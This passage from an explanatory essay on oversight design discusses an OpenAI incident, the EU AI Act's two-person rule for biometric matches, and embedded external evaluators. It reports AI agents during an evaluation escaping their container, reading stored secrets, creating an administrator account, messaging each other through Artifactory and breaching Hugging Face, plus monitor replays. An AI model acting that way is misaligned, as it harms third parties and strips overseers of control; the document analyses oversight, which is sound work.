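| 19 July | took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | an alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 |

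The breach shows that the response to an alarm can stall when nobody has a clear duty to act on it. It isn't evidence about whether two keys are better or worse than one, because OpenAI documents no joint-approval rule for stopping an evaluation and describes no case in which one person wanted to stop and another refused.

Who could have stopped the evaluation in June is unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, which leaves open who made the decision. Incident responders stopped the runs on 19 July, so people in that role had the power by then. OpenAI does not say whether the team that noticed the internet access in May could have halted anything, and it mentions no attempt to do so.

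The June responders may have found the alert reassuring once they knew its source, since a hacking test is expected to look like hacking. They already knew that agents were passing messages through Artifactory. In early July, however, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. The company had only distributed knowledge, meaning that different people held different parts of it. A rule that required two informed people to approve the restart on 7 July might have brought those parts together.

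On 19 July, responders began stopping evaluations five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because the alert did not identify which evaluation had triggered it. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all evaluations of a given type, which should help when responders cannot yet tell which run is causing the problem.

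Withdrawing the model took much longer. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything running on that family of models had shut down, but on 29 July it found and stopped another copy.

OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its current monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that this is OpenAI's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation, and that the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the July evaluations. Better monitors would presumably have helped, but the responders already had far more than 30 hours' warning, because the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach.

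OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its plan includes clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act (2024) sets a two-person rule for *remote biometric identification*, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

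Here the risky act requires joint approval, so if either person doubts the match, the organisation may not detain, question or exclude someone because of it. With the error rates of the running example, the pair would act on only 0.25% of false matches but would fail to act on 19% of true ones. That trade-off is sensible if a false match leads to the arrest of an innocent person and the organisation usually gets another chance after missing a true one.

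The same article, however, does not require a second person's agreement to stop the system. Under Article 14(4), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.

The two-person rule could still block the rescue of a kidnapped child seen on camera. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. This makes urgent action possible, but it may also exempt the authorities whose mistakes would harm people most.

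Much will depend on how "separately" is interpreted. If one officer tells another that the system has found a suspect and asks for a second signature, the second officer's check is primed, as most of the nurses' dose checks in Sydney were. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

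### Evaluators without a key

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. These *embedded evaluators* work inside a company but for another organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make them credible. Companies should choose several independent organisations, give them the access of highly privileged staff, protect them from retaliation and let them publish their findings. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board, but the letter's conditions do not include a power to stop anything.

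On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive this access. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | its findings, without a company veto but with narrow redactions that it may publicly question |
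| SecureBio at Anthropic | the chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and approved staff | two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | saved versions of the model, recorded behaviour and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | a public report |
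| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | a public report |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | the internal workings of models during training | what it learns, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each organisation will examine under the OpenAI agreements. OpenAI has mentioned public reports from the assessments in general, but the terms announced for Apollo are the most detailed.

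Neither company has announced that any of these evaluators can stop a run, revoke an agent's credentials or delay a release. The evaluators hold no key, but they can try to persuade the company and can publish their findings.

Apollo needs OpenAI's approval to publish some of what it learns. It may not report what it hears in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Publishing a warning is a protective act, so this rule requires joint approval where that does the most harm. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) soften the rule in two ways. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and although it can still block a statement by declining to attest to it, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

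In an earlier pilot with tighter terms, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, always accompanied on site. They agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Mowshowitz welcomes the November agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo's six researchers may examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. The researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, also objects that no assessor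 can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The events before the Hugging Face breach lend some support to this criticism. In late May, one internal team had the useful knowledge. An evaluator who could speak only to selected employees might never have met that team, and informal messages might have been the easiest way to find it.

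### Should an evaluator be able to stop a run?

A company that pauses its own run bears the whole loss, while much of the harm from a danger may fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face. An outside evaluator has no project to finish. Suppose the company's responders, eager to complete a run, miss half of all dangers, and an evaluator independently misses 10%. If either can pause the run, they together miss 5%. If both must approve a pause, they miss 55%, more than the company would miss alone. Adding an evaluator therefore helps catch dangers only if the evaluator can pause the run without the company's approval.

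Publication is also too slow to stop an incident. METR and Redwood finished their pilot on 11 August and published their summary on 22 October, ten weeks later. In July, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from a single Hugging Face server process to administrative control across several groups of machines.

An evaluator that can stop a run may do so too readily, because it would lose little from a needless pause but might take much of the public blame for a danger it let through. Rivals and campaigners would have a reason to lobby it. The company's own responders might also look less carefully. An evaluator that had allowed a run to continue would later have to report on the results of its own decision.

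The agreements give evaluators particular questions to study, and none sets up an outside team to answer alarms at night. Under single approval, that gap would do little harm, since the company could still stop a run by itself, but it would make the extra key much less useful.

The most awkward objection is that companies currently choose their own evaluators, and NDTV reports that experts already worry about independence for this reason. If an evaluator could halt a company's largest training run, the company would have a stronger motive to pick one that never would, or to let a strict one's contract lapse. A voluntary stopping power might therefore weaken independence more than it improved protection. A law that required the power and had someone other than the company choose the evaluator would meet this objection, though whoever chose would still have to choose well.

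A limited version still seems defensible. An evaluator could pause one run for a day, after which the board would have to decide whether it continued. A further pause would need new evidence. The company might instead require an evaluator's approval before it released a model or started an unusually risky run. The risky act would then require the second key, but the evaluator could delay a release by not answering, so the evaluator would need a deadline. Companies would also object that rivals without such a rule could go ahead.

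A more modest step is to give evaluators direct contact with boards, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks. Evaluators would not hold a key, but managers could no longer keep a warning from the people who do, the way officers in Sarajevo kept the first request for air support from Akashi.
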